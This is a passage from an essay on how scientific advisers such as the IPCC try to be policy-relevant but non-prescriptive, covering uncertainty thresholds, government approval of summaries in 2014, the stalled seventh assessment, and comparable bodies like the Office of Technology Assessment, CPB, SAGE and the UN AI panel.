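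The summary more or less met Betz's standards. It gave a range for what could be modelled and stated that the rest could not be. But a planner who needed a number would probably start from the range, whose top end was 59 cm. The summary added that the top figures would be 10 to 20 cm higher if faster ice flow increased in step with warming, and that larger values could not be excluded. If a planner thought that building a sea wall too low would be nine times as costly as building it too high, they needed a height that the sea had only a 10% chance of exceeding. Neither the range nor the extra 10 to 20 cm provided that height.

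O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, found that new observations had made IPCC authors less certain about West Antarctica than in earlier reports. But the lack of a number also depended on how the IPCC chose people for its writing groups and how they worked together, so another group with the same evidence might have given one.

### Whether scientists err on the side of "least drama"

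Hansen (2007), a climate scientist, suspected a wider habit that he called "scientific reticence". A lawyer had challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise more than a metre this century if emissions continued as usual. He couldn't name one on the spot, although researchers had seemed deeply concerned about the ice sheets when he talked to them privately.

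Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) turned this suspicion into a hypothesis in *Climate change prediction*, arguing that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they ask for more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Accusations of alarmism may make them more cautious still. In terms of the formula, they set a high threshold for warnings, as if a false alarm were worse than a missed warning. Few of them would choose that valuation if they had to defend it, and officials who read the report can't see it.

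The evidence comes from comparing old predictions with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Brysse and colleagues also note that no IPCC projection up to then had allowed for greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which contains more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. But they concede that the IPCC's first report predicted too much warming, and they find its statements about hurricanes neither timid nor alarmist. Temperature forecasts in later reports were about right.

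This is modest evidence for a claim about scientists' psychology. The predictions are few and related, since a model that underestimates melting will also underestimate sea level rise. Missing physics could explain several of the errors even if professional norms had no effect. Brysse and colleagues accept that there were probably several causes and present theirs as a plausible one.

More recent work found the opposite tendency. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to compare the IPCC's summaries for policymakers with the longer technical summaries behind them, and newspaper stories with the summaries for policymakers. They scored about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six assessments. In both comparisons, the shorter text emphasized the severe end of the range more, though it stayed within what the IPCC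 accepts.

In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke reports that the shift in the IPCC's own summaries was between 4% and 13% of the largest possible shift on the study's scale. He argues that this "comprehensively refutes" the idea that climate scientists purposely underplay their findings. That claim is too strong, because Brysse and colleagues describe a bias that arises from professional norms and needn't be deliberate. They also compare predictions with reality, while Galiani and colleagues compare one IPCC text with another. A summary can stress the top of a range that is itself too low. The shift was largest in the 2007 assessment, which also left fast ice loss out of its sea-level projections.

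Both biases could be present at once, and one wouldn't reliably correct the other. Stressing the top of the 18–59 cm range gives a coastal planner no information about West Antarctica.

### What an adviser can do

The IPCC gives fixed meanings to some of the words it uses for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" means above 90%, and "virtually certain" means at least 99%. This prevents one reader from taking "likely" to mean 55% while another takes it to mean 95%. Authors also rate their confidence in a finding, which lets them report some of Rudner's second layer of uncertainty.

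Fixed words don't solve the problem of choosing a threshold, however. In 2013 the IPCC gave "likely" ranges for sea level rise, with medium confidence. Up to a third of the probability could lie outside such a range. If a full third did, split evenly between the two ends, the sea would have about a one-in-six chance of rising above the top figure. A planner who wants a sea wall with only a one-in-ten chance of being too low would then need a figure above the range. Wikman Svahn therefore calls the choice of the "likely" range a value judgement.

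An adviser can therefore report unlikely but very harmful outcomes separately. David Frank considers this a duty for economists who advise on climate policy, because leaving out catastrophes misrepresents the uncertainty. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) traces how, over 25 years, the IPCC made more room for relevant findings in which scientists have low confidence. The IPCC's tools now include "storylines", which describe how a particular future could unfold, and a category for high-impact, low-likelihood outcomes.

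A report can't cover every conceivable disaster, so the adviser should apply the same test to dangers as to missing options and include those probable enough to change some reader's decision. For an official who thinks a missed flood is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1%, so a 3% chance of a breach belongs in the report. The pragmatic-enlightened model recommends talking to officials and residents before the analysis starts. Their answers would show which errors they fear most, and the adviser could use this to decide which assumptions to test.

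The remaining assumptions should appear next to the result, not in an appendix. The town's adviser might write that one model gives a 0.05 chance of a dangerous flood and another gives 0.3, that the difference comes from how they treat storm surges, and that neither includes the collapse of an ice sheet. The adviser could add that if the chance is 0.3, a warning makes sense for anyone who thinks a missed flood is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, but if it is 0.05, a missed flood would have to be more than 19 times as bad. Betz points out that Douglas also recommends conditional statements like these, so the two could disagree about value-free science and still write much the same report.

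## Agreeing a neutral summary: how the IPCC does it

The IPCC's authors must agree the wording of their summary with the governments that will use it, whereas the coastal town's adviser can settle the wording of a flood warning alone. A single government can hold up a sentence for hours. Whether a passage counts as neutral therefore depends partly on what delegates will accept.

### From the outline to the approved text

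An assessment starts with scoping, in which experts propose a list of chapters and governments approve it. For the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, experts met in Venice in July 2009 and governments considered their outlines in Bali three months later. Governments also nominate authors, so they have much influence before anyone starts writing.

Outside experts then comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the last draft of the summary. Authors must respond to every comment, and the 2014 volume on mitigation received more than 38,000.

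A smaller team writes the Summary for Policymakers. *The Politics of Approval*, which draws on interviews with participants, reports that two authors usually come from each chapter, and that the organizers look for people who can summarize clearly and explain the science to diplomats. In the fifth and sixth assessments, 60% of these authors came from only 14 countries, and about a third came from the United States, Germany and Britain. This helps explain why developing countries use the approval session to challenge how researchers from rich countries describe the problem.

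Governments often receive the final draft a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. The scientists who co-chair the working group run the meeting. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether each change still agrees with the chapters. When the full meeting gets stuck, the co-chairs send the passage to a contact group, where some delegates and authors look for a compromise behind closed doors. Everyone has to agree, and if they can't, they usually delete the passage.

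| Part of the 2014 mitigation report | Length | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters | About 2,000 pages | Comment on drafts, then accept the whole |
| Technical Summary | Under 100 pages | Comment on drafts, then accept the whole |
| Summary for Policymakers | 33 pages | Comment on drafts, then approve every line |

In the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired the working group on impacts, compared the session to a pair of valves. Scientists have a two-way valve and can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments have a one-way valve and can only move them out.

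This is roughly right for whole findings, but governments do get sentences added. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), written by reporters who sit in on the closed meetings, gives examples from the mitigation session in Berlin. Saudi Arabia and China wanted the introduction to state that the report recommends no particular goals. Switzerland thought this unnecessary because IPCC reports are not supposed to prescribe anything, but the meeting added a statement that the report assesses options without recommending any. The United States also got a sentence added about greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. In effect, new text needs the consent of both authors and governments, but one determined government can force a deletion.

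### Why treaty negotiations moved elsewhere

The IPCC was more openly political at first. For its first assessment, in 1990, one of its working groups debated how governments should respond to climate change, and lobbyists for oil, coal and environmental groups could suggest wording at meetings. When governments met to approve an overall report, the American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet Union wanted a mention of possible benefits to farming, and Brazil brought a new study to dispute the passage on deforestation. According to a diplomat's account in *The Politics of Approval*, the meeting ended at four in the morning, a day late, with most delegates crowded around the podium to "shout at each other".

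Several developing countries disliked this mixture of science and bargaining. Most IPCC participants came from rich countries, so a climate policy worked out there would probably have suited them. In 1990 governments set up a separate committee to negotiate a treaty, which became the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The IPCC continued as the scientific body, and by 1995 the subject of its working group on responses had changed to "economic and social dimensions".

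The neutrality rule makes sense as a condition of this split. A government that would not let the IPCC decide its climate policy could still accept its reports, provided they left the bargaining to the treaty talks. The same history explains why delegates are so quick to call a sentence prescriptive. They suspect that it settles a question that should be left to the treaty negotiators.

The IPCC's approval sessions and the UN climate negotiations have never been completely separate, because many of the same governments, and sometimes the same people, take part in both. Negotiators also commission reports from the IPCC. Few scientists had studied a 1.5 °C limit before governments included it in the Paris Agreement and asked the IPCC for a special report on it. The report gave the limit a scientific standing that negotiators could use.

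### The burning embers

The UNFCCC commits governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it doesn't specify how much warming is dangerous. In 2001 an IPCC chapter on impacts included a diagram to help them judge this, which became known as the burning embers. Each bar represents a broad reason for concern, such as extreme weather or the loss of unique ecosystems, and its colour deepens towards red as the temperature rises. The colours blur into one another because the exact boundaries between levels of risk were uncertain.

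The authors meant to describe how the risks grow and let governments decide which ones were dangerous. Reviewers disagreed about whether they had succeeded. One reviewer for the American government thought that even implying science could inform a judgement about danger was close to prescriptive, while others thought the diagram put the dangers at too high a temperature. Reviewers also disagreed about the next version, for the 2007 report. An American reviewer found the chapter almost "theological", but a German reviewer wanted it to say more about 2 °C, which was becoming a political target.

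The dispute reached the approval session for the impacts volume in Yokohama in March 2014. An earlier version of the figure had dotted lines at 2 °C and 4 °C above preindustrial temperatures. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25–29 March 2014* (2014) records what happened to them:

- Germany, Austria and Sweden objected when a revised figure appeared without the lines.
- Saint Lucia, with support from Tuvalu, Jamaica, France and others, asked for a line at 1.5 °C because governments were due to review their long-term goal in 2015. Germany agreed and said that showing 1.5 °C along with 2 °C and 4 °C would not be prescriptive.
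- Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the lines so that the figure would appear scientifically neutral.
- The authors proposed a line at every half degree. Belgium and the United States supported them, but Saint Lucia did not.

The meeting removed all the lines and put small marks at half-degree intervals on the axis.

Removing the lines was a reasonable way to avoid favouring one target, and no data was lost. Readers can still find the 1.5 °C mark and read across to see the risks. But the lines had also shown which temperatures governments were arguing about, and a policy-relevant figure should provide that sort of help. Showing all the targets under discussion, as Germany suggested, would have been at least as neutral as showing none.

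Removing the lines also left the larger value judgements in place. Field told delegates that "high" risk meant a risk of severe impacts, significant irreversible changes or persistent hazards with limited capacity to adapt, so someone had to decide which losses count as severe. When Britain said the risks looked understated, an author replied that the team had been conservative to keep its credibility. Brysse and colleagues describe a similar habit, which they call erring on the side of least drama. A reader of the finished figure could not tell that the team had been conservative.

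Delegates fought almost as hard over where the temperature scale should start. The authors measured warming from the average for 1986–2005, but Saudi Arabia wanted a preindustrial baseline. The two baselines differ by about 0.6 °C, so the 2 °C target falls at about 1.4 °C on the authors' scale. A hurried reader who looked for "2" there would see the risks of about 2.6 °C of warming since preindustrial times. The approved figure shows both scales side by side. Delegates also objected to the label "neutral" for the lowest level of risk, and the authors changed it to "undetectable".

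### Sorting countries by income

Two weeks later, governments met in Berlin to approve the mitigation summary, where they settled one dispute about prescription by adding text. Several developing countries wanted to delete the statement that scenarios likely to keep warming below 2 °C involve cutting global emissions by 40–70% between 2010 and 2050. They called it prescriptive, and several developed countries replied that it only described the scenarios. As an honest broker might well have suggested, the meeting kept the figure and added the cuts needed for two less ambitious goals, so readers could see what each goal would take.

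The delegates found no such solution for the figures that sorted countries by income. The authors had used the World Bank's four income groups to show whose emissions were growing. They said income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed. The objectors answered that income alone leaves out history, and that grouping countries by their income at one point in time biases the results. They also knew that negotiators would take the summary to the talks on a new climate agreement, due in Paris the following year.

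To see why the grouping matters, suppose that over a decade a rich country's annual emissions stay at 10 units, a middle-income country's rise from 4 to 9, and a poor country's stay at 1. Since 1850, they have emitted totals of 300, 80 and 20 units respectively.

| How the authors present the data | What a reader sees |
|---|---|
| Developed and developing countries | Developing countries' emissions doubled, from 5 to 10 |
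| Income groups | The middle-income country caused all the growth, and the poor country caused none |
| Total emissions since 1850 | The rich country is responsible for three-quarters |

All three rows are accurate, but they suggest that different countries should act. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) explains that, in the real data, emissions from industrialized countries had begun to level off while those from upper-middle-income countries were growing rapidly. The IPCC authors defended income groups partly because a simple split between developed and developing countries would hide how little the poorest countries emit.

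A contact group argued about this for three days. Some countries proposed a footnote saying that the groups had no meaning outside the report, but others thought this was not enough. On the last day the authors offered to drop the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on methods, and that failed too. The meeting then deleted four figures, two paragraphs and part of a third. One of the figures grouped countries by region, so even readers who would have accepted a different classification lost the information. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others also refused to keep references to the chapters that used income groups, and the meeting deleted those references too.

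The chapters kept the groups. The IPCC (2014) record of the session lists 13 countries, including the Bahamas and Venezuela, with reservations about the groups. This follows the rule that disagreements over policy go in the record of the meeting. But delegates also disagreed about whether this dispute was over policy. The authors thought they were describing a pattern in emissions, while their opponents thought the authors were preparing an argument about who should pay.

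### How the section on international cooperation shrank

Robert Stavins, an environmental economist at Harvard, was one of the two lead authors responsible for the summary's section on international cooperation. Stavins (2014) described what happened to that section in a letter to the working group's three co-chairs and published the letter about a week later.

The full meeting reached the section at about 10 pm on the Friday and quickly gave up on it. The co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. By some time after 1 am, the group had deleted almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the main headings. It deleted more than one sentence just because one or two countries disliked it. The full meeting approved the remaining text at about 3 am.

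Stavins wrote that nearly all the delegates, from rich and poor countries alike, rejected text that might weaken their position in the UNFCCC talks, though he did not accuse any particular country. Several of them were negotiators in those talks, and the section assessed research on the agreements they had negotiated. He called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest" and said the problem was structural. In his view, the process "built political credibility by sacrificing scientific integrity". He asked the IPCC to direct the public to the Technical Summary and the chapters instead.

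The co-chairs, Ottmar Edenhofer, Ramón Pichs-Madruga and Youba Sokona, replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They accepted that the deletions were made because governments were unlikely to approve all the findings. But they said the summary was scientifically credible because the authors had also agreed to the approved text. In their view, the summary recorded what governments could agree on at the time, although scientists would have liked them to agree on much more.

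Both letters can be right, because an author can agree that every surviving sentence is accurate and still think the result gives a poor picture of the research. The approval procedure checks sentences one at a time, so it catches errors much better than omissions, such as the warning system missing from the coastal town's list. One sentence in the approved section states that the Kyoto Protocol offers lessons about participation, implementation, flexibility and environmental effectiveness, but readers have to look in the chapter to find out what those lessons are.

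Some newspapers and blogs used the letter to attack the IPCC as a whole, and Stavins wrote a second post, also published by Resources, to limit the damage. He stressed that governments had only deleted text from his section and never added any, which made the summary less informative but not false. Earth Negotiations Bulletin records at least one small exception. The draft called the UNFCCC "the multilateral forum" on climate change. Several developing countries wanted the word "primary", and the United States objected to singling out the UNFCCC. The approved text calls it "the main multilateral forum".

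The second post also defended government approval, arguing that it gives the IPCC political credibility and makes governments read the findings and formally agree that climate change is real, dangerous and caused by people. Stavins also insisted that the session had not changed the longer documents at all. This was almost true, but the IPCC's record mentions changes to the underlying report to make it consistent with the approved summary, and a Brazilian delegate asked about an amendment to some glossary definitions.

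The IPCC was also considering conflicts of interest that same week. Its conflict-of-interest committee concluded that the panel's scientific authority would be safest if its elected leaders stayed out of negotiations that use IPCC findings. Some delegations objected that this would make it harder for developing countries with few experts to take part. Even if everyone had accepted the advice, it would not have applied to the negotiators in Stavins's contact group.

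### Three answers in *Science*

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles by people who had worked on the mitigation report. They disagreed about what had gone wrong in Berlin.

David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi defended the deleted analysis and published a chart from it. They complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of review. Victor told Howard (2014, *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*) that an ideal process would separate diplomats from scientists more firmly. He didn't expect governments to allow this, and suggested that the public look to national assessments on the most controversial topics.

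Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha took the opposite view in *Political implications of data presentation*. They thought it "misleadingly simple" to blame governments for overreaching and to ask for more insulation from them. Government approval distinguishes the IPCC's summary from the many technical reports, and without it the summary would probably matter less to policy. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier, about how to present politically sensitive data.

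In the third article, a commentary on mapmakers and navigators, Edenhofer and Jan Minx thought the procedure mattered less than the way climate policy mixes facts and values. Edenhofer told PIK, his research institute in Potsdam, that his group had tried to be explicit about its assumptions and that this approach "came under attack in Berlin". He and Minx wanted future reports to present several perspectives on disputed questions and to evaluate past policies. They warned that the IPCC would become less relevant if it couldn't get such material into an approved summary.

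Victor had a good reply to Dubash and colleagues. Almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts gave any hint of the fight over country groupings, even though governments had plenty of chances to object early. This doesn't prove that earlier meetings would fail, since a discussion might bring out objections that written comments don't. But a delegation that gains from a last-minute deletion has little reason to reveal its objection a year in advance.

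Edenhofer and Minx's proposal has the same weakness. Presenting several groupings side by side would suit the mapmaker's role, and the meeting settled the argument about emission cuts that way. But the objectors in Berlin wanted the chart removed, rather than a second one placed beside it, and the consensus rule let them force its removal.

Charles Kolstad, a Stanford economist who also worked on the report, made a more modest suggestion to make the difference between the two products clearer to the public. He thought pushing governments away from the process would be a mistake, and he was pleased that diplomats cared so much about the text. His suggestion fits well with Stavins's request for more publicity for the Technical Summary. Neither would require any government to give up its veto, so they are the most likely of these ideas to be adopted by consensus.

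### What "neutral" can mean here

Havstad and Brown also call the IPCC's claim to neutrality misleading, because they think researchers can't pass on all their judgements to policymakers. The income groups and the colours of the embers are good examples of such judgements.

Havstad and Brown suggest a more limited reading of the slogan, in which the IPCC conveys that something needs to be done about climate change but is neutral about which of the possible responses governments should choose. This describes the reports much better than the slogan does, since the burning embers diagram makes it clear that the IPCC thinks 4 °C of warming would be bad.

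Making the narrower claim still means taking a side against anyone who thinks nothing needs to be done. Under Edenhofer and Kowarsch's definition, a report is prescriptive only if it takes a stance on values the public still disputes, so the claim is not prescriptive as long as nearly everyone accepts that severe climate damage is worth avoiding. This defence is weaker when a large country's government rejects the whole effort.

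At the approval session, IPCC authors work to a more practical standard than the value-free ideal that Gundersen's interviewees supported. *The Politics of Approval* describes their main task as judging whether a proposed change still agrees with the chapters. They care strongly about what gets into the summary because they know that hardly anyone outside their field will read a whole chapter. Checking changes against the chapters stops delegates from inserting falsehoods but does little to prevent vagueness. When the Berlin meeting discussed the finding that fossil fuels had caused about 80% of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010, Saudi Arabia wanted to remove the words "fossil fuels" and use a longer period. The approved sentence is accurate but a little harder to read, giving 78% for 1970–2010 and mentioning a similar share for the last decade of that period.

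Berlin was an unusually bad week, so the whole procedure shouldn't be judged by it. In *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, Hai (2025) used a much larger set of records from negotiations between governments at the IPCC. Hai estimated each country's position from what it asked for and found that governments try to move the IPCC's account of the scientific consensus towards their bargaining positions in the climate talks. Greater scientific certainty may sharpen these arguments, because a precise finding makes it clearer which countries would have to pay. That is a problem for the linear model, in which settling the facts should make agreement on policy easier.

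### The chair's speech in Baku

Governments approve the summary line by line, but nobody approves the chair's speeches this way. Pielke has accused the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, of advocacy when he spoke at COP29, the UN climate conference in Baku in November 2024.

The best case for Skea is that the governments in Baku had already chosen their goals by adopting the Paris Agreement's temperature limits, so a scientist who tells them how far their plans fall short is answering a factual question. Pielke accepts such statements when the speaker states the condition, as in "if you want to limit warming to 1.5 °C".

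The defence fails once a speaker moves from describing what the goals require to urging governments to meet them. Few people in Baku would have objected to that, but the IPCC's rule makes no exception for popular recommendations. A private scientist could give the same speech and be open about advocating, but the chair attends as head of the IPCC, so listeners would find it hard to separate his personal views from the panel's.

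### The seventh assessment

The IPCC is now working on its seventh assessment, and governments have been arguing mainly about when the reports should come out. The date matters because the second global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement, ends in 2028.

Governments meeting in Hangzhou, China, in February and March 2025 agreed on the outlines of the three main reports but not on a timetable. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute that favours the earlier dates, wrote that most governments wanted all three reports in time for the stocktake, while India, Saudi Arabia and China led the opposition. A meeting in Lima in late 2025 also failed to settle the timetable (Carbon Brief, *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history*, 2025), as did one in Bangkok in March 2026.

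In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time in a row. They did narrow the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
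| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Supporters of the earlier dates want governments to have the latest evidence when they finish the stocktake. Opponents say that authors, whom the IPCC selected only in August 2025, would have less than three years, and that fitting the reports to the stocktake would politicize the science. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so only the physical science report would be ready for it under any of the four options. Under options 1 and 4, governments would still have the other two reports before they draw political conclusions at the end of the year. Under option 3, they would have to draw those conclusions without new evidence on how to respond to climate change.

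Neither timetable is neutral, because publishing in time for the stocktake gives the reports more influence over that negotiation than publishing afterwards. If relevance means bearing on a decision that policymakers face, the earlier dates fit the IPCC's slogan better, provided the authors can do the work properly in the time. The opponents' point about time is fair, but the charge of politicizing science could apply to any date that governments choose with the stocktake in mind, including a later one.

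The United States has largely withdrawn from these negotiations. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025), Hangzhou was the first IPCC session it had ever missed, and it has since announced that it will leave the panel. Its departure removes one possible veto, but also a delegation that argued in Berlin for keeping the references to the income-based chapters. The panel also loses the country that supplied 14% of the summary authors in the last two assessments, more than any other.

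The deadlock also held up the budget. After an online session in early December 2026, the governments agreed on partial funding for 2027, which Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes as a narrow escape from a financial "precipice". They postponed the timetable decision again, so the authors are writing three reports with no agreed completion date.

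## Other bodies that advise without recommending

Several advisory bodies besides the IPCC have promised to inform policy without recommending it. They differ in who sets the question, who chooses the options and who approves the text. Few advisory bodies let governments approve their text line by line, as the IPCC does.

| Body | Who sets the question | Who picks the options | Who signs off the text |
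|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Mostly committees of Congress | The office's staff | The office, though a board of politicians decides on release |
| CPB, a Dutch economic institute | Political parties | The same parties | CPB |
| SAGE, a British emergency advisory group | Ministers and officials | Scientists and officials | SAGE |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, in broad terms | The panel | The panel, by broad consensus |
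| International AI Safety Report | Governments, in broad terms | The writers | The writers |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get what the founding Act called "competent, unbiased information" about the effects of technology (quoted in *Section 230*, a 2025 history of an American internet law). The Act also required the office to identify alternative programmes and compare their effects. A typical report explained a technology and then set out several things Congress could do, often including nothing, with arguments for and against each. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office and decided whether to release its reports, but releasing a report didn't mean they agreed with it.

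In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber explains the office's neutrality as a survival strategy. A president's adviser has one employer, who can reward loyalty, but the office worked for many committees whose members disagreed with each other, and any of them might attack its budget if it seemed to take sides. On this account, the staff could hold political opinions but had a strong reason to keep them out of their reports. This incentive is a more reliable basis for neutrality than good character, but it mainly protects views that somebody powerful holds. An option that neither party liked had nobody on the board to defend it.

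The strategy didn't stop the office from publishing unwelcome findings. In 1984 it released a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. The Defense Department objected, but the office stood by the paper and stayed open for another 11 years. Carter came close to prescribing policy by telling Congress what not to base it on, whereas a strict science arbiter would have given only the odds of success.

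Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own staff. In 1995 they abolished the office by cutting off its funding, although Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, led an effort to save it. In Bimber's account, neutrality had made the office few enemies but had also left it with few supporters willing to fight for it. Its reports went mostly to committees, and many ordinary members of Congress had little contact with it.

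Taking sides would not necessarily have helped the office last longer. An office known for favouring Democrats would have been an even easier target in 1995. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes and does make recommendations, lost about a quarter of its budget in the same period but survived. It was much larger, and Congress relied on its audits. Being hard to replace may protect an adviser better than neutrality does.

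### The Dutch election costings

Dutch voters get a comparison of options before most general elections. CPB, a government institute for economic analysis, works out how each participating party's plans would affect public finances, jobs, purchasing power and poverty. It published the twelfth edition, *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), shortly before the October 2025 election. Ten of the 27 parties on the ballot took part. The table shows how government spending would change by 2030 under some of their plans, in billions of euros at 2026 prices. Total spending in 2026 was €553.2bn.

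| Plan | All spending | Health | Education | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | +30.4 | +16.1 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| VVD (conservative liberals) | +20.6 | +6.4 | −0.4 | +9.4 |
| JA21 (right-wing) | +24.3 | +6.7 | +3.0 | +7.1 |
| CDA (Christian Democrats) | +35.2 | +10.5 | +1.4 | +9.4 |
| GroenLinks-PvdA (greens and Labour) | +45.3 | +17.9 | +4.1 | +9.4 |
| D66 (progressive liberals) | +49.4 | +8.7 | +6.2 | +9.4 |
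| Volt (pro-European) | +77.2 | +11.0 | +3.9 | +9.4 |

This is a good way to avoid missing an option, because the people who want a policy put it on the list themselves. CPB doesn't rank the plans and tells readers that the publication is not a voting guide. The publication also makes vague promises comparable. For example, a voter can see that the VVD and GroenLinks-PvdA differ by €11.5bn on health, which would be hard to work out from their manifestos.

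The figures still need careful reading. Volt's total looks very large partly because the party would replace nearly all benefits top-ups and tax credits with a single household allowance. A tax credit lowers tax revenue, while an allowance counts as spending, so the switch raises both recorded spending and recorded taxes. Someone who looked only at the first column would overestimate how much Volt wants to expand the state.

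Critics have long charged that parties write policy to suit the model, and the rules make this possible. CPB analyses a list of measures each party submits, not its published manifesto. It also largely ignores whether the civil service could carry the measures out, and admits that some would be impossible to complete within the government's term. A party can therefore submit a tax reform that looks good in the results but that no minister could introduce by 2030. In the 2023 round, shortened by an early election, CPB (2023) counted only measures worth more than €200m, up from €100m in 2021. Ten popular promises of €150m each would have cost €1.5bn without appearing in the results. This doesn't prove that parties game the exercise, but someone could check by comparing the submitted lists with the manifestos.

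A model can also favour some parties even when CPB applies it to all of them in the same way. In *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA*, an opinion piece written before the results came out, Bomhoff (2025) complains that CPB keeps its model simple by treating the supply side of the economy alike for every party. In Bomhoff's view, this helps GroenLinks-PvdA and harms JA21 and the farmers' party BBB. If a party expects lower business taxes to produce growth, a model without that effect will show the lost revenue and little of the benefit. CPB does note that GroenLinks-PvdA's higher business taxes would hurt the investment climate. But it describes some trade-offs only in words, and a paragraph about investment is much less useful in a television debate than a figure for poverty.

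Jaspers (2025) gives an example of such a debate in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*. Frans Timmermans, who led GroenLinks-PvdA, attacked the VVD on television because its plans would push more than 150,000 people into poverty, while his own would lift 170,000 out. CPB warns that its results are not forecasts and are mainly useful for comparing the parties. Timmermans did compare the parties, but his audience probably took both figures as predictions about 2030.

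A party that expects an unwelcome result can decline to take part. The PVV, a far-right party that had won the most seats in 2023, stayed away, so voters had no comparable figures for a leading contender. The Socialist Party and Forum for Democracy also stayed away. CPB is in no obvious danger of being abolished, although it concedes in *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* that the exercise has always been somewhat controversial. After the 2025 election, the three parties forming a government asked for an analysis of their agreement. In *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026), CPB and PBL, its environmental counterpart, concluded that the agreement would raise employment in the long run but reduce income security and increase the national debt relative to the economy. Politicians of many parties use the figures against each other, which gives them a reason to keep CPB that Congress lacked with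 the Office of Technology Assessment.

### SAGE's shortlist of September 2020

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brings scientists together to advise the British government in a crisis. By September 2020, Covid infections were rising quickly again. The minutes of SAGE's 58th meeting, on 21 September, contain a shortlist of five measures that "should be considered for immediate introduction":

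- a "circuit-breaker", meaning a short lockdown to bring infections down
- advice to work from home for everyone who could
- a ban on contact inside homes between different households, except for support bubbles
- the closure of bars, restaurants, cafés, indoor gyms and services such as hairdressers
- online teaching at universities and colleges unless face-to-face teaching was essential.

The word "considered" leaves ministers free to choose among the five measures. But SAGE also wrote that a package of measures would be needed to reverse the rise in cases, that single measures were unlikely to be enough, and that failing to act would have catastrophic consequences. SAGE was therefore recommending that the government soon adopt some combination of the measures.

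One could defend this as a conditional statement with the condition left out. The government had already said it wanted to stop the virus from overwhelming hospitals, and SAGE told it what that would take. But the condition matters as much here as it does for the 1.5 °C target, because people disagreed about how much hardship to accept to reduce infections. SAGE noted that ministers would also have to weigh the economic costs, which other officials were analysing. A companion paper set out the likely effects and harms of each possible measure, and is closer to an honest broker's list than the minutes are.

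The day before the meeting, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had also spoken to several experts outside SAGE, including Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan, who doubted the case for another lockdown. This widened the debate, but nobody gave ministers a document comparing the expected deaths, costs and uncertainties of Gupta's approach and SAGE's five measures.

On 22 September Johnson told people to work from home if they could and ordered pubs to close at 10 pm. He had adopted one of SAGE's five measures. The government published the minutes on 12 October, and the next day the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, cited them when he called for a circuit-breaker. Johnson resisted until 31 October, when he announced a four-week lockdown for England.

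In the argument that followed, people often treated the circuit-breaker as SAGE's recommendation and forgot the other four measures. Publishing the minutes three weeks late made this more likely, because by then readers were looking for evidence that the government had ignored a warning. A shortlist gives an adviser little protection against this once ministers reject most of it and the figures get worse.

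### The rules of the UN's panel on AI

The founding resolution of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence contains a version of the IPCC's rule. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025, asks the panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The panel synthesizes existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. It presents the report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and other interested groups are supposed to discuss policy.

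The Secretary-General recommends the panel's 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. Governments therefore have a say in who writes the report, but the members had full discretion over the text. According to their disclaimer, the report reflects a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

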